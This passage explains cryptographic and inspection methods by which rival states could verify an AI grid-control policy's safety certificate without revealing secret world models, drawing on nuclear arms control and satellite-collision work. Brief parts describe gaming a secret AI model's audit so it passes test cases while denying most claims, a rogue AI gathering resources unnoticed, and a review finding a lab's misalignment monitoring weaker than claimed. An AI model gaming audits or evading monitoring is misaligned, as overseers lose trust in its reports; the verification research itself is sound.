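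A more general approach is to prove that a checking program ran correctly. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* runs an ordinary program and produces a proof of the result. The owner could give it the secret model, policy and certificate, along with the few hundred lines of checking code that Dalrymple and colleagues envisage. This would also keep the certificate hidden, and the certificate could be of any kind the code can check, including one for probabilities or continuous systems.

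The drawback is speed. PANDA's specialised prover takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as CROWN on its larger networks, and a general-purpose machine may well be slower. If checking a certificate in the open took an hour, a thousandfold overhead would make it take six weeks. General-purpose systems are improving, though. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Setty, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that is much faster, supports standard programming languages and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

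These machines also contain far more code than the checker they run. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) points out that a bug in any of several components, even a wrong multiplication, silently invalidates every proof the machine produces. The paper's project is using AI to verify such components mathematically. Rival states would need the whole machine verified this way, because an owner who found a bug first could use it to certify an unsafe policy.

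## Checking that a hidden model is true

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed world model can be valid even if the model doesn't match the real world. Suppose a state's grid has no backup, so its yearly chance of a long blackout is 2%, and the agreed limit is 1%. The state writes a model that includes a buried backup line, commits to that model, and proves that the policy meets the limit in the model. The rival's checker accepts the proof, although the line doesn't exist.

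Secrecy makes a false model of a grid harder to detect, because engineers who could read the model might notice that it includes more cable than anyone has ever made. This is the main objection to zero-knowledge certification between rivals. Better cryptography doesn't solve the problem, because the rival needs some evidence about the grid itself.

### Valid proofs about bad models

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found the same gap in a field that already has working systems. A company keeps its AI model secret but proves to an auditor, in zero knowledge, that the model is accurate on a set of test cases. If the company sees the cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that does well on them and badly on everything else.

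In one example, an insurer saves money by denying claims. It puts the auditor's test cases into its training data with the correct answers, and around each case it adds slightly altered copies, all labelled "deny". A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions, learns from this data to answer the test cases correctly and deny nearly every other claim. The insurer trains the tree honestly on this data, so it could prove that it followed the agreed training procedure.

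In the team's experiments, a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and score less than 30% on fresh cases from the same source. Common statistical tests did not detect the forgery, because the insurer could add more copies of the audit cases to its training data until the data resembled the audit set. Six of the nine published schemes the team examined were at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their papers suggest as an option.

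The cryptography worked correctly in all these attacks. The auditor received a true statement about 1,000 particular cases but wanted one about future customers. A rival that accepts a proof about a hidden grid model is in a worse position than the auditor, because the owner wrote the whole model and not just the training data.

### Tests that the owner can't prepare for

Luck and colleagues' remedy is to change the order of events. The company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh cases at random, and the company proves that the committed model does well on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$, tests $n$ cases and tolerates an error rate of $t+\delta$ in the sample. A model whose true error rate exceeds $t+2\delta$ then passes with probability at most

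$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points, that probability is less than one in 1,000. The company usually sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor has to collect new ones for the next audit.

Fresh cases for testing a world model are measurements that the owner could neither choose nor foresee. Real faults are too rare to provide enough of them. If a fault has a 10% chance of happening each year, 50 faults would take about five centuries. The states could hold drills instead. The rival would pick a time at random, the owner would disconnect a main power line at short notice, and both would watch whether the region keeps its power. If the AI failed, operators would reconnect the line.

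Suppose a grid passes if the AI fails in at most four of 50 drills. A grid with no backup, where the AI fails 20% of the time, would pass only about 2% of the time, while a grid with the buried line would almost always pass. A grid with mobile generators, which also meets the agreed limit, would fail more than a third of the time, so the states would need more drills to test it fairly. The drills also need to come at short notice, because a state that knew the dates could hire generators for the day, much as the insurer trained its model on the audit set.

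Drills also reveal information about the hidden backup. If the rival at first thought the four kinds of backup equally likely, 50 drills without a failure would raise the probability it assigns to the buried line from 25% to about 80%, because the AI fails least often with that line. Drills also cover only conditions that the states are willing to stage. The certificate may have to hold during a storm or a cyberattack as well, and the rival still depends on the model for those cases.

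### Declarations that a state opens one site at a time

Arms control negotiators face a similar problem when a treaty requires a state to list its weapons and bases. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme designed for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start. Handing one over would have given a possible attacker a list of targets before North Korea knew whether the talks would succeed.

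The scheme works as follows:

1. North Korea places a grid of 151,200 points over its map, roughly a mile apart. For each point it commits either to a description of the site there or to the statement that there is none. Random numbers in the commitments make the two kinds look alike.
2. It hashes these commitments together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short string remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*, and the final string commits North Korea to every entry at once.
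3. To open one entry, North Korea reveals it along with 18 other hashes from the tree. The United States recomputes the final string and checks that it matches. It learns nothing about the other points.
4. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the entry.

North Korean diplomats could bring the string to the first meeting on a piece of paper and open the entries as the talks progressed. They might prefer to start with sites the Americans already knew about, but choosing entries at random would give the inspectors better evidence about the rest. North Korea would also have to agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites could watch for movements.

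The scheme also helps expose omissions. If the United States suspects a hidden missile store, it names the coordinates and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry declares no site, a special inspection follows, and finding missiles there would prove that the declaration was false. This risk gives a state a reason to declare everything from the start.

The owner of a grid could commit to its world model in the same way, with an entry for each place, and use the same string in its safety proof. Inspectors would then check the same entries that the proof relies on. But a buried line would pass through many map squares, and opening the entry for any of them would reveal part of its route.

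*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to records that keep changing. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new record. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeys the treaty's rules, for example that the journey took a plausible time or that dismantling happened at a permitted site. The commitments don't reveal how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, each country can ask the other to open selected fields. In the prototype, producing a proof took about 33 minutes and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so neither country has to trust the other's.

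These proofs show that the records follow the rules, but not that a warhead is at its recorded location. Perry and Zhukov rely on incentives for that. Both countries already keep inventories for their own use, keeping a second, false set would make it easier to lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. The argument partly applies to a power grid too. To support an imaginary buried line, the owner would have to invent years of loads and repairs that matched the public record of faults. But false grid records would be less dangerous to keep, because they wouldn't put a nuclear weapon at risk. The rival would also see too few of the records to catch most mistakes.

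Opening a field can reveal more than its contents. If Russia learns that an American warhead underwent maintenance in Texas and that the maintenance record links to an earlier one, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas when the earlier record was made.

### How many entries inspectors have to check

Suppose a committed model has $n$ entries, of which $k$ are false, and inspectors check $m$ entries at random. The chance that they check at least one false entry is

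$$P = 1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}.$$

For a model with 1,000 entries:

| False entries | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 92.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 (1%) | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

Random checks are good at exposing widespread falsehood. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them on containers of nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency aims for a detection probability of 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material. If a state has taken a little material from many containers, inspectors can find the theft by precisely measuring a small fraction of the containers.

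The owner of a grid with no backup can fake one with a single false entry, the one for the buried line. If inspectors check 50 of the model's 1,000 entries at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 950, which would reveal almost the whole model. If the owner is honest and the line is real, the same 50 checks have a 5% chance of revealing it. When a certificate depends on a single secret entry, the chance of catching a liar is at most the chance of exposing an honest owner's secret, however many entries the inspectors check.

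A 5% risk of being caught could still deter a lie if the penalty were large enough. If the state gains $G$ by lying successfully and loses $L$ if inspectors catch it, the expected loss from lying exceeds the expected gain when $0.05L > 0.95G$, so $L$ must be more than 19 times $G$. A penalty of that size would be hard to impose through a treaty between hostile states.

Inspectors can also check a false entry without recognising that it is false. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to look for nuclear warheads on satellites, gives an approximation for the effect of such errors. If inspectors check a fraction $f$ of the satellites and recognise a warhead on a checked satellite with probability $\kappa$, they miss all $D$ warheads with probability about $(1-\kappa f)^D$. If inspectors check 50 of the 1,000 entries with $\kappa = 0.8$, their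 chance of exposing at least one of 50 falsehoods is about 87%, compared with 92.8% if they recognise every falsehood they check. For a single falsehood, the chance falls from 5% to 4%.

All these figures assume that the owner can't influence the sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, built a system that ensures this. The owner registers its commitment with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that no single party controls publishes a random number that determines which entries the owner must open.

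An owner could still cheat by registering several versions of the same data and showing only one whose random sample missed the bad entries. With ten bad entries in 1,000 and 100 checks, a single sample misses them all 35% of the time. An owner with five secret attempts would escape detection 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. They point out that sampling can't show that the data is complete. Philippe, Glaser and Felten's map reduces this problem for sites, since every point on it has an entry.

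### Inspecting without learning

Inspectors could check the model much more effectively by going straight to the entry that matters. One visit to the buried line would show whether it exists, but it would also reveal the line's location to the rival, which the zero-knowledge proof was supposed to hide.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they must confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. One option is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead and displays only whether it passes. As Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains, an inspector could rig such a device to extract secrets, and the owner could rig it to pass a fake.

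Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never produces the sensitive measurement. As an analogy, suppose the owner of two cups of marbles wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. If each cup holds 30, the owner secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 in both. If the cups held different numbers, the owner could fill the buckets so that both totals came to 100, but only by guessing which cup the inspector would empty into which bucket. A cheating owner would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds.

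With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. They pass through the object and form bubbles in a set of detectors, which the owner has preloaded with the negative of the expected image. If the object matches a reference warhead, every detector ends up with the same count, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a blank image.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this method with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The correct arrangement gave a flat image of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. Three altered arrangements were easy to detect, but a fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder. The team recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for such small changes.

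The team also calculated the chance that a host escapes detection after presenting one genuine reference item and nine fakes. The host prepares one genuine preload and nine that match the fakes. The inspector has a 10% chance of assigning the genuine preload to the reference item, in which case everything matches. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the host escapes with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Repeating the test reduces this probability.

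Fast neutrons also can't by themselves distinguish weapon material from a well-chosen substitute, as Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian note in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). Methods developed at MIT can make that distinction because they respond to particular isotopes. They hide the warhead's composition behind a foil whose composition only the owner knows. Inspectors still learn more than a yes or no. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), they could work out the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and the foil, which set an upper limit for the warhead alone. A thicker foil makes that limit too loose to be useful.

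In the latest version, inspectors see only two counts. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built the measuring circuit without software or computer chips, using about 500 ordinary electrical parts large enough to X-ray and test individually. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a significance of six standard deviations. The team tested it on simple plates, but has not yet tried it on objects with the right materials in the wrong shape.

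All these methods show that an object matches a reference, so they need a reference warhead known to be genuine. Vavrek and colleagues call establishing one an open question. They suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and take a warhead from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for deterrence. Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has yet attempted to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. The prospects have worsened since New START expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic arms, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026).

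A grid has few parts an inspector could compare in this way. The units in a battery store might be of the same type as one the inspector picked from a factory, but a buried line has no duplicate to serve as a reference. The inspector would also have to bring the equipment to the store, which would reveal the store's location even if the measurement revealed nothing.

### Satellites and signed sensors

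A rival can check some opened entries against satellite images it already has, which reveals little beyond the entries themselves. The images won't show a buried line, but old ones might show the trench dug for it. Outside data can also help inspectors decide where to go. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes using electricity data to pick out sites that may contain hidden computers, then inspecting those sites and some random ones. If a visit to the right site succeeds with probability $d$, two independent visits both fail with probability $(1-d)^2$, which is 4% when $d$ is 80%.

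When the rival acts on such data by naming coordinates for a challenge, it shows the owner what it suspects, and perhaps how much its satellites can see. The owner must limit the number of challenges, or the rival could check every point on the map. Satellites can also make the warhead records less secret. If a commitment arrives just after a convoy leaves a base, the rival can guess which warhead the record concerns. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that such correlations are possible.

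Sensors that sign their readings would supply evidence continuously. A meter on the backup line could attach a cryptographic signature to each reading, and the owner could then prove in zero knowledge that the signed readings agree with the committed model, without showing them to the rival. Luck and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for training data, in which each person signs their own record so that a company can't invent or duplicate people.

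Both states would have to trust the meter. The owner would worry that it contained a hidden transmitter, and the rival that someone could steal its signing key. Kowitt and colleagues describe a way to check for tampering such as a transmitter, in which the rival supplies $n$ copies of the meter and the owner takes apart all but two. The chance that tampering escapes notice is then at most $2/[n(n-1)]$, or about 2% for ten copies. To protect the key, the rival would need seals or repeat visits to show that nobody had opened the meter.

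A signature also proves only which meter produced a reading. An owner with no buried line could connect the meter to a generator in a shed. To rule that out, an inspector would have to see what the meter was attached to, and would then find the line. The owner could make the line harder to pick out by fitting meters at every large substation and letting inspectors check them all. Most of those sites are already visible from space, but the inspectors would also see the equipment inside.

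## Letting each state check the policy in its own private model

The two states could share the policy and the safety specification, and each could test the policy in a world model that it builds itself and keeps secret. Neither state would have to verify its rival's model, because neither would rely on it. Each would report only whether it accepts the policy, which would go into use if both accept.

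Each state checks the policy only in its own model, so it doesn't need to trust the other's. A policy that both accept is safe as long as at least one of the two models is accurate. A state that added a nonexistent backup line to its own model would mainly be deceiving itself.

Private checks work well for harms that begin and end in one country. Suppose the owner's AI controls the flow through a power line between the two countries' grids. The rival can use demand records that the owner has never seen to check whether the AI might cut power to the rival's hospitals on a winter evening. The owner can check for blackouts at home without disclosing its buried line. But the rival needs a copy of the policy, and may be able to extract part of the owner's model from it.

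### Harms across the border

A long blackout in the owner's country might spread to the rival's. Suppose this happens 30% of the time, and the rival has a 0.5% yearly chance of a long blackout from other causes. If the owner's yearly risk is $p$, the rival's total risk is at most $0.5\% + 0.3p$.

| Backup in the owner's grid | Owner's yearly risk | Rival's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buried line | 0.2% | 0.56% |
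| Battery store | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| Mobile generators | 0.8% | 0.74% |
| None | 2% | 1.1% |

The rival doesn't know which row is true. If it guards against all four possibilities, it calculates 1.1% and rejects a policy that actually meets the 1% limit. If its spies wrongly report that a grid with no backup has a battery store, it accepts a policy that breaks the limit. The owner can't do the calculation either, because the rival keeps the 30% and 0.5% figures secret.

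The rival may also miss a harm altogether. If the owner has a secret laboratory whose pathogen store fails after four hours without power, the rival's model will probably not contain the laboratory, even as a possibility.

### Refusals without reasons

Under this scheme, each state has a veto and doesn't have to justify using it. The rival might refuse the grid policy because it has found a real danger, or because it wants a concession on trade. A state that is behind in AI also gains from any delay to the leader.

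The owner can't easily tell these cases apart. Even an honest rival has good reason not to explain a refusal, since the explanation could show how to black out its cities. Suppose 10% of policies fail the rival's check, and the rival refuses all of those plus a quarter of the policies that pass. It then refuses 32.5% of all policies, and about 69% of its refusals are bluffs. An owner that worked this out might start ignoring refusals, including the real warnings.

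The rival could commit to its model before it sees the policy and then prove in zero knowledge that the policy fails in that model. This would stop it from refusing a policy that passes. But it could still exaggerate risks in the model before committing to it.

### Revising a policy that one state refuses

After an honest refusal, the owner's engineers still don't know what to repair. Their own model gives a risk of 0.2%, so they might halve the AI's failure rate for a grid with the buried line. But the rival refused because its model allows for a grid with no backup, and its worst case would stay at 1.1%. If the engineers reduced the share of faults the AI fails to contain without a backup from 20% to 16%, the rival's worst case would fall to 0.98% and it would accept. This improvement may be easy, but the engineers have no reason to try it.

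The two models can also imply opposite changes to the policy. Under the owner's model, it might be best for the AI to draw emergency power from across the border during a fault, while under the rival's it should disconnect the line at once. If the states shared a model, they could trace the dispute to a particular assumption, but with private models they see only that every version of the policy suits just one of them.

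The states could make revision easier by agreeing on the general laws, such as the formula $0.5\% + 0.3p$, and keeping only the inputs private. They would then know what they disagreed about, but neither could evaluate the formula alone.

### Computing with secrets from both sides

*Secure multi-party computation* is a method by which parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One version splits every secret number into random-looking shares. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, gives an example in which three servers add 25 and 33, keeping only the last two digits of every result:

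| | Shares of 25 | Shares of 33 | Sum of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 57 | 44 | 1 |
| Server 2 | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| Server 3 | 55 | 59 | 14 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 58 |

The owner of the 25 picks 57 and 13 at random and chooses 55 to make the total correct. Anyone who sees only two of the shares learns nothing, because the third share, and therefore the secret, could be any number. Each server adds the two shares it holds, and the three results add up to 58.

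In Varkel's example, a separate analyst receives the total. Two states would do better to compute only whether the total exceeds some limit, because either a total or an average would reveal each side's number to the other. Comparing or multiplying secret numbers is slower than adding them because the servers have to exchange messages.

Two parties can also compute without outside servers with a *garbled circuit*, which *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) describes. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates, replaces every possible 0 and 1 with a random string, and encrypts the gates. The other party works through the gates without knowing which strings stand for 0 and which for 1.

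The two states could use either method for the cross-border risk. The owner would enter its 0.2%, the rival would enter its 0.5% and 30%, and both would learn only that the total is below 1%. The rival would still learn from the pass that the owner has some kind of backup, but it would no longer have to refuse a safe policy out of ignorance.

### Satellite collisions

The closest working example concerns satellites. In 2009 an American commercial satellite hit a disused Russian one, producing more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 cm across. Operators could avoid such collisions more easily if they exchanged precise orbits. But according to *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025), states fear that this would help an enemy shoot down their satellites, and companies fear revealing how long their satellites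 will last.

The calculation needs four things from each operator: the satellite's position, velocity and radius, and a 3-by-3 table describing the uncertainty in its position. That makes 16 numbers. The method assumes that both satellites move in straight lines during the brief encounter, and looks at the plane at right angles to their relative motion. If their predicted separation in that plane is $(x_m, y_m)$, their combined uncertainties are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and their radii add up to $R$, the probability of a collision is

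$$P = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\iint_{x^2+y^2\le R^2} \exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_m)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_m)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]dx\,dy.$$

If the satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres and the uncertainty is 100 metres in each direction, $P$ is about 0.5% when the predicted miss distance is zero and 0.07% when it is 200 metres.

Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, showed that secret sharing could handle this calculation. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a version for two operators that combines secret sharing with garbled circuits and takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. They proved it secure against an operator that follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it receives. They also showed how to add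 authentication codes that make the operators follow the protocol during the calculation.

ShareSat, which the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing with the European Space Agency, reveals only which satellites are involved, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. Processing each close approach takes about seven minutes. Orbit files list a satellite's position only at intervals, so the system must estimate the positions in between. In Varkel's tests on real orbits, straight-line estimates were wrong by 15 km on average. Fitting a curve through six points reduced the average error to 3 cm, well within the target of one metre. Varkel did not measure how much the remaining error affects the collision probability.

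*The Final Security Frontier* (Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest result. A related calculation, for steering two nearby satellites clear of each other, took 7.38 seconds on radiation-tolerant hardware. Only the uncertainty tables were encrypted, because observers on the ground can measure positions anyway. Leaving public information unencrypted would also help with a grid, whose general laws are public. But this timing is for the case where both parties follow the protocol. For another task, inspecting a satellite from several points, protection against active cheating raised the time from 0.28 to 2.7 seconds.

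Adoption has been much slower than the technical progress. In October 2025, almost twelve years after Kamm and Willemson's paper, Cybernetica (2025) had validated ShareSat only in the laboratory and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to integrate it. Its chief scientist, Dan Bogdanov, lists both the technical work and building international trust among the project's challenges.

RAND anticipated the difficulty in a 2014 report for DARPA, the American military research agency. The method is useful only to parties with a moderate level of trust, because those that trust each other highly can simply share their data and those with very little trust won't believe each other's inputs. Its best-known early uses, an auction among Danish sugar beet farmers and an Estonian study linking tax and education records, each took place within a single country.

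### From one formula to a certificate

A collision check evaluates one known formula on 32 numbers, but certifying a policy usually involves a search, such as one for a ranking function that falls at every step towards safety. An owner that uses a zero-knowledge proof knows its whole model, so it can search with ordinary software and use cryptography only for the proof. When two states combine secret models, neither knows the combined model, so the search has to run inside the joint calculation.

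Searching is especially slow when the data must stay secret. Ordinary software saves time by abandoning dead ends, but its running time then depends on the secret data. RAND notes that hiding this dependence can mean making every run take as long as the worst case. One common sorting method takes roughly 10,000 steps on average to sort 1,000 items, but a million in the worst case.

Simulation may be easier than searching for a proof. Suh and colleagues designed a protocol that draws random positions for two satellites under encryption and counts how many lead to a collision. Two states could similarly simulate 10,000 years of their connected grids. If the true risk were 0.56%, the estimate would typically be off by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is accurate enough to compare with a 1% limit. But the AI would make thousands of decisions in every simulated year, and the joint calculation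 would have to include them all. The states would also have to repeat the simulation for every combination of the possibilities they haven't assigned probabilities to.

It is more practical for each state to do most of the work separately. The owner certifies its own grid in its private model and obtains the 0.2%, and the rival does the same for its own risks. Only three numbers then go into the joint calculation, which makes it even smaller than a collision check. This works only if the countries affect each other in just a few ways, which is plausible for two grids that share one power line but much less so for a policy that acts across the world for decades.

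The joint calculation hides each side's inputs but does not ensure that they are true. RAND notes that a satellite operator who enters a false orbit risks being caught, because others can observe the satellite. Military plans can't be checked this way, so one side can enter a false plan to get clues about the other's real one. A grid's hidden backup is closer to a military plan in this respect.

The rival could also extract secrets by entering false inputs, such as 0.7% and 100% instead of its real 0.5% and 30%. The total would then be $0.7\% + p$, which is below 1% only if the owner has the buried line. A pass would therefore tell the rival that the line exists, although the states had agreed to ask a much less revealing question.

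### The Gaia Network

Federated designs extend the idea of private models to many participants. One example is the Gaia Network, which its designers offer as a more practical route to the goals of Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. It works somewhat like the web. Participants host models of what they know best, such as a particular farm, and others can query those models for the probable results of a plan. Several models of the same thing can coexist, and participants choose the ones that predict best.

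Owners keep their own models but still share much of what the models contain. In 2023 the company Digital Gaia built a prototype for managing farmland, working with conservation projects in Colombia. Each model in the prototype shares its parameters and current state with its peers, and in a model of a power grid, that information would include the secrets. The wider design also lets people and organisations use the network's data for any purpose. Participants can add to the network's contents but not delete anything, so a state that published a secret by mistake could not withdraw it.

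The designers recognise that some industries won't join without a way to query models privately, but they leave designing one to a later paper. They also treat transparency as a safety feature, because it would make it harder for a rogue AI to gather resources unnoticed. The network relies on participants correcting their models when predictions turn out wrong, and doesn't require formal proofs. This suits farmland, which people can keep measuring, but a rival might learn that a model of a power grid was wrong only after a long blackout.

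## Trusted intermediaries

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a rival that a conclusion follows from a hidden world model, but it can't show whether the model leaves out something important. A trusted intermediary can judge this because it reads the model itself. It then reports only an agreed conclusion.

Suppose the owner's model treats faults in the grid as if they never affected the buried line. In fact, half of all faults come from floods that also put the line out of service. The AI then fails to contain 2% of the other faults but 20% of those that floods cause, so the yearly chance of a long blackout is

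$$0.10 \times (0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.20) = 0.011,$$

or 1.1%, compared with 0.2% in the model. The policy breaks the 1% limit even though the line exists and has the stated capacity. Inspectors who checked the model's entry for the line would find it accurate, and a proof based on the model would be valid. An engineer who read the whole model would probably ask about floods.

An intermediary that reads both states' models could also find dangers that neither state can see alone. For example, it could compare how long a blackout in one country might last with how soon a secret laboratory's pathogen store would fail without power.

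METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a domestic example of what an intermediary can learn from inside access. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't see those examples, so they have to take METR's word for this. Two rival states would have to trust an intermediary in the same way, with much more at stake.

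### International inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency has handled other countries' secrets for decades. Its model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, requires it to ask for only the information it needs and to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can have inspectors read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them to the agency. It can also refuse a particular inspector and have its officials accompany the ones it admits. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from 1997, it can arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment that inspectors don't need to see.

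The owner of a grid could adopt most of these rules. Inspectors could read the world model in the owner's capital, on a computer with no network connection, and leave with a one-word verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that escorts have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades. But an escort can't stop an inspector from remembering the route of the buried line. If the line stays in use for 30 years, the rival has that long to bribe or blackmail someone who knows where it is.

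The agency's rules also let it give specific details to its Board of Governors when the board needs them. The board's 35 member states include the United States, Russia and China, so a rival might be among the recipients. The agency's usual work is less sensitive than reading a national world model would be. The agency mostly tracks nuclear material at civilian sites, and it has never held a full account of a great power's military forces.

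In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a state with evidence of another's violation often wants to reveal it but fears exposing how it got the evidence. They argue that an organisation that can act on the evidence without circulating it reduces this fear. Using new data on intelligence disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases, they found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes tribunals and to trade and investment disputes, where companies' confidential data raise a similar problem.

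The evidence is encouraging, but it has limits. The agency's reforms came in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had alarmed many governments, so states may have shared more because of those events rather than the reforms. Researchers can also count only the disclosures that come to light. In the nuclear cases, states shared intelligence about other countries, such as a photograph of a reactor, and risked losing a source. The biggest difference is that a state sharing its own world model risks revealing how it could be attacked.

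Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. China might reasonably doubt the neutrality of an agency that relied on American intelligence to judge a Chinese world model.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its staff, and it relied on their intelligence services for equipment and analysis. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying.

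In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post (*U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.*) that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. His sources, who included American government employees, said the equipment picked up Iraqi military communications for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had separately approved an operation to listen for signs that Iraq was hiding weapons, so the boundary between inspection and espionage was already unclear. American officials acknowledged helping the inspectors with intelligence but denied using them to undermine the Iraqi government.

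The story appeared after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998 and the inspectors had left. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission that employed them directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

According to Gellman, the leak came through equipment that a member state had supplied, without any inspector having to betray anyone. The public learned of it only because insiders talked to journalists. A grid owner that admitted inspectors would therefore have to vet them and examine every device they brought. The bombing also shows how much harm a leak can do, since a state that uses inspections to gather intelligence may be choosing targets soon afterwards.

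### How a secure enclave works

A computer could replace the inspectors, as long as neither state can look inside it or change what it does. A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the operating system or administrator reading its data. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access from other software.

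The two states also need to know which program is in the enclave. They can find out through *remote attestation*, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe. For a grid certificate, it could work as follows:

1. The states agree on a program, such as a small certificate checker, and each computes its hash.
2. Each state sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
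3. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the result, together with the random number, using a secret key inside the chip.
4. Each state checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with its own.
5. The owner then sends its world model in encrypted form. The program decrypts it inside the enclave, checks the certificate and releases a signed pass or fail.

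In symbols, the attestation is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{program}),\ \text{random number}\big),$$

where $sk$ is the chip's secret key. The owner can also commit to its world model beforehand, and the enclave can confirm that it received the same model.

Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running an AI model in an enclave added less than 7% overhead. An enclave could therefore finish an hour-long certificate check in about 64 minutes, instead of the six weeks that a general-purpose zero-knowledge system might need. But running only a certificate checker in an enclave involves no more judgement than a zero-knowledge proof, so it would also miss the floods.

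### Why a rival may distrust the chip

Two reports examine how enclaves might let one state test another's AI models while keeping the models' weights and the test questions secret. The cryptography would be much the same for a world model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. They expect secure testing to be several more years away if the chips have flaws that nobody can repair. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, though these three could trust one another far more than rival states could.

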